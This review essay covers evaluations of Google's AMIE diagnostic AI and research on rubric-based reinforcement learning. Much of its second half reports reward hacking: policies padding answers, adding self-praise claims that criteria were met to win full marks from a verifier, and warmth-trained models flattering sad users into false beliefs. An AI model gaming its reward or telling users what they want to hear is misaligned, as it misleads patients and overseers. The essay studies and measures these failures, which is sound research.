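A reviewer objected that the researchers had assumed nearly every patient was ill, whereas much of primary care is ruling disease out. In response, the researchers added ten scenarios, most involving no new disease. AMIE again seemed to do better on these, but ten cases were too few for a significant result.

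One good impression could have raised many of AMIE's ratings, so its lead on nearly all of them does not amount to dozens of separate wins. In what looks like a halo effect, the simulated patients even rated AMIE higher on whether it would keep their information confidential, which they could hardly judge from a text chat.

A halo effect is less likely to explain the diagnostic result, because the specialists were comparing a list of diagnoses with a known answer. They still had some discretion, since a closely related diagnosis counted as correct. As a check, another Google model, Med-PaLM 2, also compared each proposed diagnosis with the correct one. It was given only the names of the two conditions, so nobody's manner could influence the comparison.

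Med-PaLM 2's marks showed a similar trend, but AMIE's lead was significant only when at least four diagnoses per list were counted. Every physician had listed at least three, so from the fourth onwards AMIE could also benefit from a longer list. The specialists may therefore have been slightly generous to AMIE. Med-PaLM 2 may also have marked less precisely, since its agreement with the specialists was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect).

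### Equally good diagnoses from the physicians' conversations

AMIE might have diagnosed better because it asked better questions, or because it made better use of the answers. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and asked it for a diagnosis.

By Med-PaLM 2's ratings, AMIE diagnosed about as well from those transcripts as from its own, and significantly better than the physicians in both cases. Patients had typed a similar number of words to AMIE and to the physicians. When the researchers cut the conversations short at various points, AMIE still diagnosed equally well from both sets. Its advantage therefore seems to have come from interpreting the information rather than gathering it.

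AMIE received higher marks for empathy than the physicians, yet its conversations were no more useful for diagnosis. This is weak evidence against the idea that a warm manner helps diagnosis by encouraging patients to say more, because the simulated patients played scripted cases. A frightened or embarrassed real patient might tell only a kind doctor something that an actor would reveal to anyone who asked.

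The result also makes it harder to credit the critic with AMIE's diagnostic lead. The critic's medical feedback was mainly about asking better questions, but AMIE's questions were only about as productive as the physicians'. They may have been less productive without the critic. AMIE's better interpretation could have come from PaLM 2, from the exam questions, or from the reasoning steps AMIE followed before each reply. In those steps it summarised the case, updated its list of diagnoses, then drafted and revised an answer. The instructions for the revision also called for empathy, so AMIE's warmth in the trial did not come from the critic alone.

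### Longer answers in a text chat

AMIE wrote far more than the physicians. Tu and colleagues warn that its longer, more structured answers may partly explain its high marks for empathy, because they could suggest that the doctor had spent more time on the patient. They make a similar point about the specialists' ratings in their preprint. The critic had asked for concise replies, so including a criterion in writing evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will meet it.

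Length, kindness and medical content can go together, as in the published consultations with a 45-year-old woman who had chest pain. Both the physician and AMIE said they were sorry to hear about her symptoms. The physician asked sensible questions, then told her to go to an emergency room if the pain came back. AMIE explained that the cause might be her heart, acknowledged that this was worrying, and told her to get examined immediately. The scenario's probable diagnosis was angina or a heart attack, so AMIE's advice was safer as well as longer and more considerate. A specialist could have preferred AMIE's consultation for any of these reasons.

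The actors playing patients may also have known which doctor was the AI. The researchers delayed AMIE's replies to disguise it, but told the reviewers that the actors could often have identified it if asked.

The physicians were at a disadvantage too, because they were not used to consulting by live text chat and had only two practice sessions. A pilot study of a later AMIE, in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), suggests that this matters more for some skills than others. An automated marker scored AMIE and primary care physicians in text, audio and video consultations, using a rubric for each case:

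| Skill | Doctor | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | AMIE | 78% | 78% | 82% |
| History-taking | Physicians | 58% | 78% | 73% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | AMIE | 93% | 90% | 98% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | Physicians | 75% | 80% | 76% |

When physicians could talk rather than type, they matched AMIE at history-taking, but their diagnostic scores hardly changed. The estimates are imprecise, with margins of roughly 10 points either way for history-taking. Still, text chat seems more likely to explain a gap in conversational skill than a gap in diagnosis. The pilot's published scores don't include empathy, so they can't show whether physicians would also catch up there.

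### What the critic contributed

The trial compared AMIE with physicians, so it can't isolate the critic's effect. That would require a version of AMIE trained the same way but without the critic. Neither the preprint nor the *Nature* paper reports such a version.

They tested the inner loop by comparing each of 1,142 practice conversations about common conditions with its revision after one round of criticism. AMIE itself scored both versions on four qualities from a British examination for physicians: showing empathy, addressing the patient's concerns, looking after the patient's welfare, and confirming that the patient understood. On average, the revised conversations scored higher on all four.

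All four qualities concern how the doctor treats the patient, although welfare includes safety. The test did not cover diagnosis. It also used the same model as doctor, patient, critic and judge, so any bias in AMIE's criticism could also affect the scores it gave as judge.

To show that AMIE was a fair judge, the researchers compared its verdicts with specialists' verdicts on the trial's 159 pairs of consultations. For each pair, AMIE could choose its own consultation, the physician's or a tie. The table shows how often AMIE's verdict matched the specialists' median rating, and how often an individual specialist's verdict did.

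| Quality | AMIE | Individual specialists | Always giving the commonest verdict (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 76% | 73% | 71–75% |
| Addressing concerns | 69% | 70% | 65–71% |
| Patient welfare | 68% | 67% | 59–68% |
| Confirming understanding | 77% | 72% | 65–71% |

AMIE matched the median about as often as the specialists did, but the last column makes this less reassuring. A judge that gave the most common verdict every time, without reading the conversations, would nearly match AMIE on the first three qualities. This is a rough estimate, worked out from the researchers' figure for how well a judge would do by guessing at random in proportion to the specialists' verdicts.

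AMIE may have been a better judge than these figures suggest, since the individual specialists did no better. But the check only weakly supports using AMIE to compare two versions of its own conversations, because the trial's pairs also differed in author, length and style. A judge that just favored long answers could have done well on them.

No published version of the study tested whether the critic improved diagnosis. Peter Szolovits, one of the journal's reviewers, thought self-play was the key to AMIE's performance and was surprised that a model judging its own work had not gone "off the rails". The researchers replied by describing the diagnosis filter and their check of AMIE's ratings, but did not report a comparison with the critic removed.

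The filter showed which conversations ended in an accurate diagnosis, so the researchers could have counted how many passed before and after criticism. That would have provided some evidence, but it would not have settled the question, because the critic had the correct diagnosis and could reveal it. In the carpal tunnel example, its comments named the condition. AMIE could do better after such a hint without becoming better at diagnosis. The fair test is to train AMIE with and without the critic, then compare the two versions on new patients.

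The published evidence shows only that the critic's revisions improved qualities close to manner, as judged by AMIE itself. Nobody measured how the critic changed AMIE's capability, so AMIE can't be used as an example of a system that became nicer without becoming more capable. The filter also separately favoured accuracy during training, which a critic that judges manner alone would not do.

### Later versions without the training loop

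Later versions of AMIE did well without this kind of training. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer Google model, that let patients send photographs, heart tracings and medical documents. During each consultation, the system recorded the information it had gathered and the questions still to ask, instead of relying on self-play training. In 105 scenarios, specialists rated it above primary care physicians on 29 of 32 general scales, including empathy and diagnostic accuracy, and on seven of nine scales for handling images and documents.

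The researchers still used an AI critic to test the system during development. It assessed diagnosis, information gathering and treatment plans, and checked for invented facts. The result suggests that a system with a strong enough base model can outscore physicians on both bedside manner and medical skill without learning from a critic's revisions. It can't show how much those revisions helped the older version.

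Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried AMIE with real patients, a harder test of whether a good manner goes with good medicine. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. This version used Gemini 2.5 Pro with no extra medical training. Patients reported high satisfaction, though the study had no comparison group. The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons.

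AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 per cent of cases. Evaluators who didn't know which list was whose found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners. The clinicians had an advantage because they saw the patients and received AMIE's transcript. The evaluators rated the two sets of treatment plans similarly safe and appropriate, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The patients never saw AMIE's plans, so their satisfaction could not reflect how practical or cost-effective those plans were.

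## Training on medical and scientific rubrics

AMIE's critic had no instructions on how to weigh empathy against a correct diagnosis. A rubric sets the weights in advance by assigning points to each criterion. Developers now use rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions, where a good answer has many parts and no program can check it. In the best-documented failures, the models learned to add more content rather than to sound kinder.

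### How points become a reward

For each criterion, the verifier gives a yes or no verdict. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts into a reward like this:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w_k is the number of points for criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Points are positive for things a good answer should contain and negative for faults, and an answer earns the points for a fault by avoiding it. The reward lies between 0 and 1.

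Suppose a rubric for the warfarin question gives one point for mentioning each of nine things, such as the risk of bleeding, its warning signs and paracetamol as an alternative. A tenth criterion, worth −1, is that the answer contains a false medical claim. The curt answer mentions four of the nine things and makes no false claim, so it scores (4 + 1)/10, or 0.5. A page-long answer mentions all nine but falsely claims that taking ibuprofen with food removes the risk of bleeding, so it scores 0.9. The penalty for the false claim would have to exceed five points for the curt answer to score higher.

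Most of the training runs below use the algorithm group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, it compares a group of answers, usually 16, by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Even a slightly higher reward can therefore have a strong effect when the group's rewards are close together.

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Language models write many other rubrics. The rubric-writing prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) classes critical facts and safety checks as "Essential", reasoning and completeness as "Important", and style as "Optional". A rubric that follows this scheme should give few points for a pleasant tone.

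A rubric can still reward odd things. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an automatically generated rubric for a question about the usual age for nursemaid's elbow, a common childhood elbow injury. One sentence would answer it, since most cases occur between the ages of 1 and 4. One of the rubric's 16 criteria rewards brevity, but no answer could stay brief and also meet others that require a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and two synonyms for the condition, each used at least twice.

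### Credit for content that isn't there

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained one copy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and another on 19,806 science prompts. They did this once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which was not used in the training, marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92 per cent of the criteria in each field.

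Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and measured what share of them, weighted by points, all three panel members rejected.

| Domain | Weak verifier, start | Weak verifier, end | Strong verifier, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The share can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the verifier more, because the verifier's mistakes account for more of the new credit as the policy runs out of real improvements to make. But the weak verifier's scores kept rising after the panel's had stopped. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450.

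Even with the weak verifier, the policy was therefore still much better than the original by the panel's standard. HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 marked, followed the same course, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 and then falling to 0.277, while the policy with the strong verifier reached 0.316. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their share of rejected credit also rose by about 25 points.

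The researchers sorted 53,447 of these false credits by cause. In 36 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the verifier credited something the answer did not state. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same.

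None of these causes involves tone, but this analysis would probably have missed it if a kind or confident manner had swayed the verifier. GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations behind the categories, and it was told to describe only the logical structure of each mistake.

Confident claims did earn undeserved marks from the verifier in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first trained a model to imitate answers from a larger model that was given the rubric, then applied reinforcement learning with science rubrics. The policy learned to include statements that its answers met the criteria. One answer about deriving a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from physics, got full marks with a statement that it was factual, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long.

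By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75 per cent of the policy's answers for language of this kind. When the researchers had the same verifier re-mark the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. As with GPT-4 in Wu and Aji's experiment, the judge could detect the problem but acted on it only when instructed to. The search flagged only 1.7 per cent of answers from a policy whose first stage of training used the larger model to guide the policy's own attempts word by word, and re-marking lowered that policy's score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

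Very small verifiers can fail at the more basic task of telling whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two answers for each of 493 HealthBench criteria, one to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, changed its verdict as it should have in only 37.7 per cent of pairs. Another small model wrote the answers, so some may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

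### A better verifier and a worse answer

The strong verifier removed most of the false credit, so its policy is a better test of the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues compared that policy's answers with the original model's on 500 medical prompts. Judges from the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

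| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges rated factual correctness on a scale where 5 meant one or two minor errors and 3 meant three or four errors, so the drop in that rating corresponds to roughly one more error per answer.

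However, the judges without the rubric had instructions to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and to score an answer with many items and several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is almost exactly the comparison they then made, so the figure of 78.4 per cent might be lower with a plainer prompt.

Results on HealthBench are also more mixed. By the physicians' criteria, the trained model scored nearly 50 per cent higher than the original. AI judges without a rubric still found its answers less accurate and much less concise, but their overall rating fell by only 0.24. Among comparisons where a majority of judges chose a winner both with and without the rubric, the original won 57 per cent when the judges had no rubric. Whether the training made these answers worse depends on how far one trusts the AI judges' overall impression over the physicians' criteria.

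Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause lies in what rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical rubrics, and found that 90.2 per cent of the points rewarded the presence of something:

| What the criteria reward | Share of points | Met by original model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering topics and stating facts | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
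| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Avoiding errors and unwanted content | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Many of the points for facts do reward knowledge. One criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. But an answer that says this and makes a false claim elsewhere loses very little, because rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include but can't anticipate every error.

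The trained model's answers were almost three times as long as the original model's (5,778 characters against 2,086). When the researchers followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). So the extra errors may have come mostly from making more claims at about the same error rate.

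Warmth had little to do with the 13.5-percentage-point rise in the total rubric score. Weighting the improvement in each group of criteria by the group's share of the rubric points attributes about 10 percentage points of the rise to facts, 3 to safety disclaimers and 0.6 to style. The style criteria don't necessarily concern warmth; the paper's example is a criterion for clear language without jargon. The measured gain was in completeness. The policy might also have become warmer or colder, but the judges did not rate warmth.

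The evidence about the cause is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain with a different balance of points. They trained each combination of domain and verifier only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary by chance. AI models supplied all the ratings. On individual criteria, the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts typically agree with each other, but no experts chose between complete answers.

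In *Autorubric*'s small instruction-following run, answers became shorter instead of longer, and the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The researchers had used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, so the result probably overstates the improvement. A model following precise instructions may have less to gain from adding material than one answering an open medical question.

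### A planted bonus for kind closing words

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested tone more directly, by planting a known bias in the critic. They call the set-up CHERRL. One judge marks the answer against the rubric, a second looks for a chosen feature, and the policy trains on the sum:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

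Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. This bonus is large, since the researchers counted any clean score above 0.5 as success. The tone condition rewarded polite or reassuring closing phrases. Other conditions rewarded particular words, a particular layout, or praise for the answer itself.

The policy was Qwen3-4B. The table shows its scores after training on HealthBench, along with two general benchmarks.

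| Training | HealthBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Rubric only | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Rubric plus bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Rubric plus bonus for kind closings | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Rubric plus bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

Training on the rubric alone added 4.6 points on HealthBench, and training with the tone bonus added 0.4. Unlike most others, this experiment includes a comparison policy trained in the same way by a critic that does not reward tone. The result suggests that rewarding a kind manner can prevent a policy from learning most of what it otherwise would have. The policy trained with the tone bonus still ended no worse than it began, so on HealthBench it does not count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, though the policy rewarded for self-praise does. Scores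 on the two general benchmarks were almost the same with and without the tone bonus.

The effect may not be as large with ordinary critics, which probably reward warmth much less than a fixed bonus of half a mark does. Each result also comes from one run of one small model, and a stock phrase at the end of an answer is a limited form of warmth.

The policy quickly learned to exploit the tone bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues say hacking starts once the bonus has clearly raised the score and the rewarded feature has become common in top-scoring answers. On HealthBench, it started at step 68 for kind closings, step 91 for certain words and step 460 for self-praise.

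They explain the order by looking at the first 60 steps. Kind closings were about equally common in good and bad answers (an odds ratio of 1.02), so learning to answer well didn't discourage them. Self-praise was more common in bad answers (0.57), so the rubric initially discouraged it. The policy could also produce kind closings on request 99 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the special layout.

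On a second dataset, which tests instruction-following, the tone bonus produced no hacking. The researchers suspect that the policy seldom ended its answers that way there, so it rarely encountered the bonus. This explanation fits Razin and colleagues' work.

Policies have also learned to exploit such biases when nobody planted them. Wang, Hao and colleagues cite earlier work, including Huang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), as reporting length bias, self-praise, a flattering tone and other ways of exploiting the judge.

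To catch reward hacking during training, the researchers built an AI agent that reads the policy's answers and total scores from different stages. The agent can compare early and late answers, run its own statistics and narrow down when a habit began, but it has no access to the separate bonus. It detected hacking in all six runs tested. Its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average, and for kind closings it gave step 75 instead of 68. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each stage separately, missed three of the six runs, including the one with kind closings. A single polite ending looks normal, so this hacking is visible only as a trend across stages. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

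### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make the reward harder to exploit. At each training step, their method leaves out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria for each prompt, so the policy can't rely on any one of them. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair.

Suppose one answer leads the group by ten points because of a single ten-point criterion, and another leads by ten because it does one point better on each of ten criteria. Dropping each criterion with a probability of one half cuts both leads to five on average. But the first answer's lead is either zero or ten, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second's stays close to five, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The model should therefore learn more steadily from broad improvements than from tricks that satisfy a single criterion. The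 researchers offer this only as an intuition for why the method might work.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the models' answers to different questions every 20 steps. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's marks peaked and then declined. The table gives that judge's percentage scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. "Late average" covers steps 400 to 600.

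| Test | Full rubric, best | Full rubric, late average | Half dropped, best | Half dropped, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science test, the policy trained on the full rubric performed much better at its peak than the policy trained on the reduced rubric did later in training. Stopping training near that peak would therefore have helped more than dropping criteria and continuing.

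The medical gains may also be partly due to chance. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the full rubric gave a late average of 23.2 and dropping half the criteria gave 26.2, the largest medical gain in the study. When the researchers repeated the run with dropped criteria, it scored 23.1. A variant that drops near-duplicate criteria together beat the full rubric both times, scoring 25.1 and 25.9. The 7-point gain on the science test is less likely to be due to chance.

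Late in training, the policies lost mostly substance. By then, the policy trained on the full rubric was filling its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists. At step 600, the largest model met 31.3 per cent of HealthBench's context-awareness criteria when trained on the full rubric and 44.0 per cent when trained with half the rubric's criteria dropped. The shares for the communication criteria were nearly the same, at 35.4 and 35.9 per cent.

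If the best policy appears partway through, a developer needs to know when to stop, and the verifier's score is no help because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{average}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\right]$$

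Here x is the prompt, y is an answer written with the rubric in view, and the logarithms are averages per token. The value is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write answers that meet the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and its correlation with that score was at least 0.91. But it can't detect a flaw in the rubric, because it uses answers that follow the rubric as the ideal.

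### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to repair the rubric in advance. Their system, RubricArmor, has one AI model write a seriously flawed answer that still earns full marks. In one example, the answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the name. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

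The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Rubrics that a model had written in a single pass picked the better answer 70.1 per cent of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The best rival method reached 74.0 per cent and RubricArmor 77.1 per cent. The repaired rubrics were barely longer, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. When the attacker described possible flaws without writing an actual answer, the figure was only 71.7 per cent.

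The researchers then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 everyday chatbot requests, none chosen for being medical or scientific. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The smallest model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6 per cent before training to 18.2 per cent with the one-go rubrics and 24.3 per cent with RubricArmor. The strongest model gained much less, rising from 40.0 per cent to 41.7 and 42.4 per cent respectively.

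GPT-4.1 judged all these contests. The researchers call the results indirect evidence that their method reduces reward hacking. RubricArmor kept its lead when the benchmarks adjusted for length and formatting, but they did not adjust for warmth.

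## Does training for warmth lower accuracy?

The bonus that Wang, Hao and colleagues gave for kind closing words limited what a policy learned but did not make it worse. A more serious possibility is that warmth itself makes a model less accurate. If so, a critic that favours warm answers could make a policy worse than it was before training. Two research groups have tested whether warmth lowers accuracy, and they disagree. Both mainly trained models to imitate warm answers, without a critic, so their results concern the effects of warmth however a model acquires it.

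### Five models retrained on warmer answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations, balanced across factual, creative, technical and other requests, from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style, then trained each model to imitate the rewrites over two passes through the data.

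An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for the rewriting. GPT-4o had to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, offer reassurance, validate feelings and say "we", while keeping every fact and adding little length. These changes go well beyond adding a friendly opening line. A model that learns to talk like a devoted friend may also learn to avoid saying unwelcome things, as devoted friends sometimes do.

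The researchers then gave the original and warm models 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if someone were asking about a relative). They added 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, GPT-4o marked the answers, and humans checked a sample.

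The warm models made more errors than the original models on all four tests. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points, or about 60 per cent more errors. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe the worse combinations of model and question rather than the average.

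### Sad users and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence to each question, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals', in percentage points.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
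| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness harmed accuracy more than emotion in general did, since anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, but the warm one says it is sorry they feel down and agrees that the Earth is flat.

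The warm models were about 40 per cent more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief, a gap of 11 percentage points. Some of that gap isn't sycophancy, because the warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user expressed no belief. The false belief seems to account for the remaining 4 points or so.

### Ruling out other causes

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school maths problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, though Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Most therefore seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. A developer who ran only the standard tests would miss this problem.

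Length doesn't explain the errors either. The warm answers were shorter than the originals (734 characters against 877), and the gap in errors was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

In the most important check, the researchers retrained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with cold answers that were direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79 per cent of the test conditions.

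Ibrahim and colleagues made the cold training answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes that GPT-4o introduced while adding warmth would probably have carried over into the cold answers. The cold models still performed well, so faulty training data is an unlikely cause of the warm models' lower accuracy.

The cold control doesn't fully rule out a loss of accuracy from the retraining itself, because learning to answer directly may improve accuracy, which could hide that loss. Also, Llama-8B, the one model that clearly lost general knowledge, had no cold version.

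### The same conversations with their original tone

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of training data caused much of the decline in accuracy. A model that learns from new data can lose skills that the data doesn't require. ShareGPT, the training data, consists largely of long chats, while most tests use a single question.

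To separate the two effects, they retrained Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. They prepared three versions of the answers. The first kept ChatGPT's original wording as a control. The second used Ibrahim and colleagues' warm style throughout. The third matched the tone to the request, with direct answers on facts and code, firm ones for mistaken users, professional ones on medicine and safety, and warm ones for personal troubles.

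They also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that more closely resembled the tests. GPT-4o wrote warm and matched-tone versions of the answers, but this experiment had no neutral control.

The table shows changes from the original models. The accuracy column gives the average change, in percentage points, across the three models on seven tests of maths, logic, code, general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine. CounselBench rates empathy from 1 to 5 in answers to mental health questions. MASK pressures a model to say something false, for example by requesting an article that proves the moon landing was a hoax, and checks whether the response contradicts the answers the model gives without that pressure.

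| Training answers | Accuracy | Empathy | MASK, Llama | MASK, Qwen3 | MASK, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, original tone | −7.0 | −0.50 | −16 | +32 | −26 |
| ShareGPT, warm | −5.6 | +0.60 | −8 | +34 | −11 |
| ShareGPT, matched tone | −5.2 | −0.38 | +20 | +37 | +4 |
| Test-like data, warm | −0.7 | −0.05 | −23 | −9 | −13 |
| Test-like data, matched tone | −1.6 | −0.04 | −8 | +20 | −6 |

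In this experiment, retraining lowered accuracy, but using warmer answers did not consistently lower it further. In the first two rows, models trained on the original answers lost at least as much accuracy on average as models trained on the warm ones. The warm models scored about 1.1 points higher for empathy. Across the ten tests other than CounselBench, the warm version beat the original-tone version in 16 of 30 comparisons, tied in three and lost in 11. Llama did slightly worse with warm answers on six of its ten tests, but DeepSeek did better with them on eight.

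### What the control leaves open

The control shows that a drop in accuracy after warm training doesn't prove that warmth caused it. But the control doesn't show that warmth is harmless, because the warm answers had been rewritten, while the original ones came straight from ChatGPT as it was in 2023 or earlier. Any other improvements from the rewriting could have offset some harm from the warmth. A fairer control would have the same language model rewrite every answer in a neutral tone.

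Ibrahim and colleagues' cold training is close to that control, and it caused little or no loss of accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because Shi and colleagues used small models and trained them more heavily. Their models saw about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, and their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was twice what Ibrahim and colleagues used for open-weight models. Heavier training of smaller models should cause more general damage, which could hide a modest effect of warmth. For the same reason, some of the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found in Llama-8B may have come from the retraining.

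Another difference is that Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in their own words. Since Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did nearly as well as the originals on multiple-choice MMLU, a multiple-choice test might well miss the problem they found.

The difference is greater still for sycophancy. Shi and colleagues tested whether models would agree with a user's opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, not whether they would accept false claims. The original models resisted the user's view only 4 to 6 per cent of the time, so their scores had little room to fall. These results therefore can't contradict the finding that warm models more often affirm false beliefs.

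### Lower honesty with test-like data

Shi and colleagues attribute the much smaller accuracy losses in the experiment with test-like data to the closer match between training and tests. That is plausible, but the experiment changed too much at once to identify the match as the cause. Its training set was also less than a third of the size of the other one, and a model that trains less usually forgets less. GPT-4o also wrote all the answers.

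It is also a weak test of warmth, because average empathy on CounselBench hardly changed after warm training. It rose slightly for Llama and DeepSeek and fell for Qwen3. The models evidently didn't become much warmer towards people asking about their mental health, although CounselBench has only 100 distinct questions, and scores from the researchers' purpose-built empathy evaluators did rise in most comparisons. A small change in warmth could be expected to have a small effect on accuracy.

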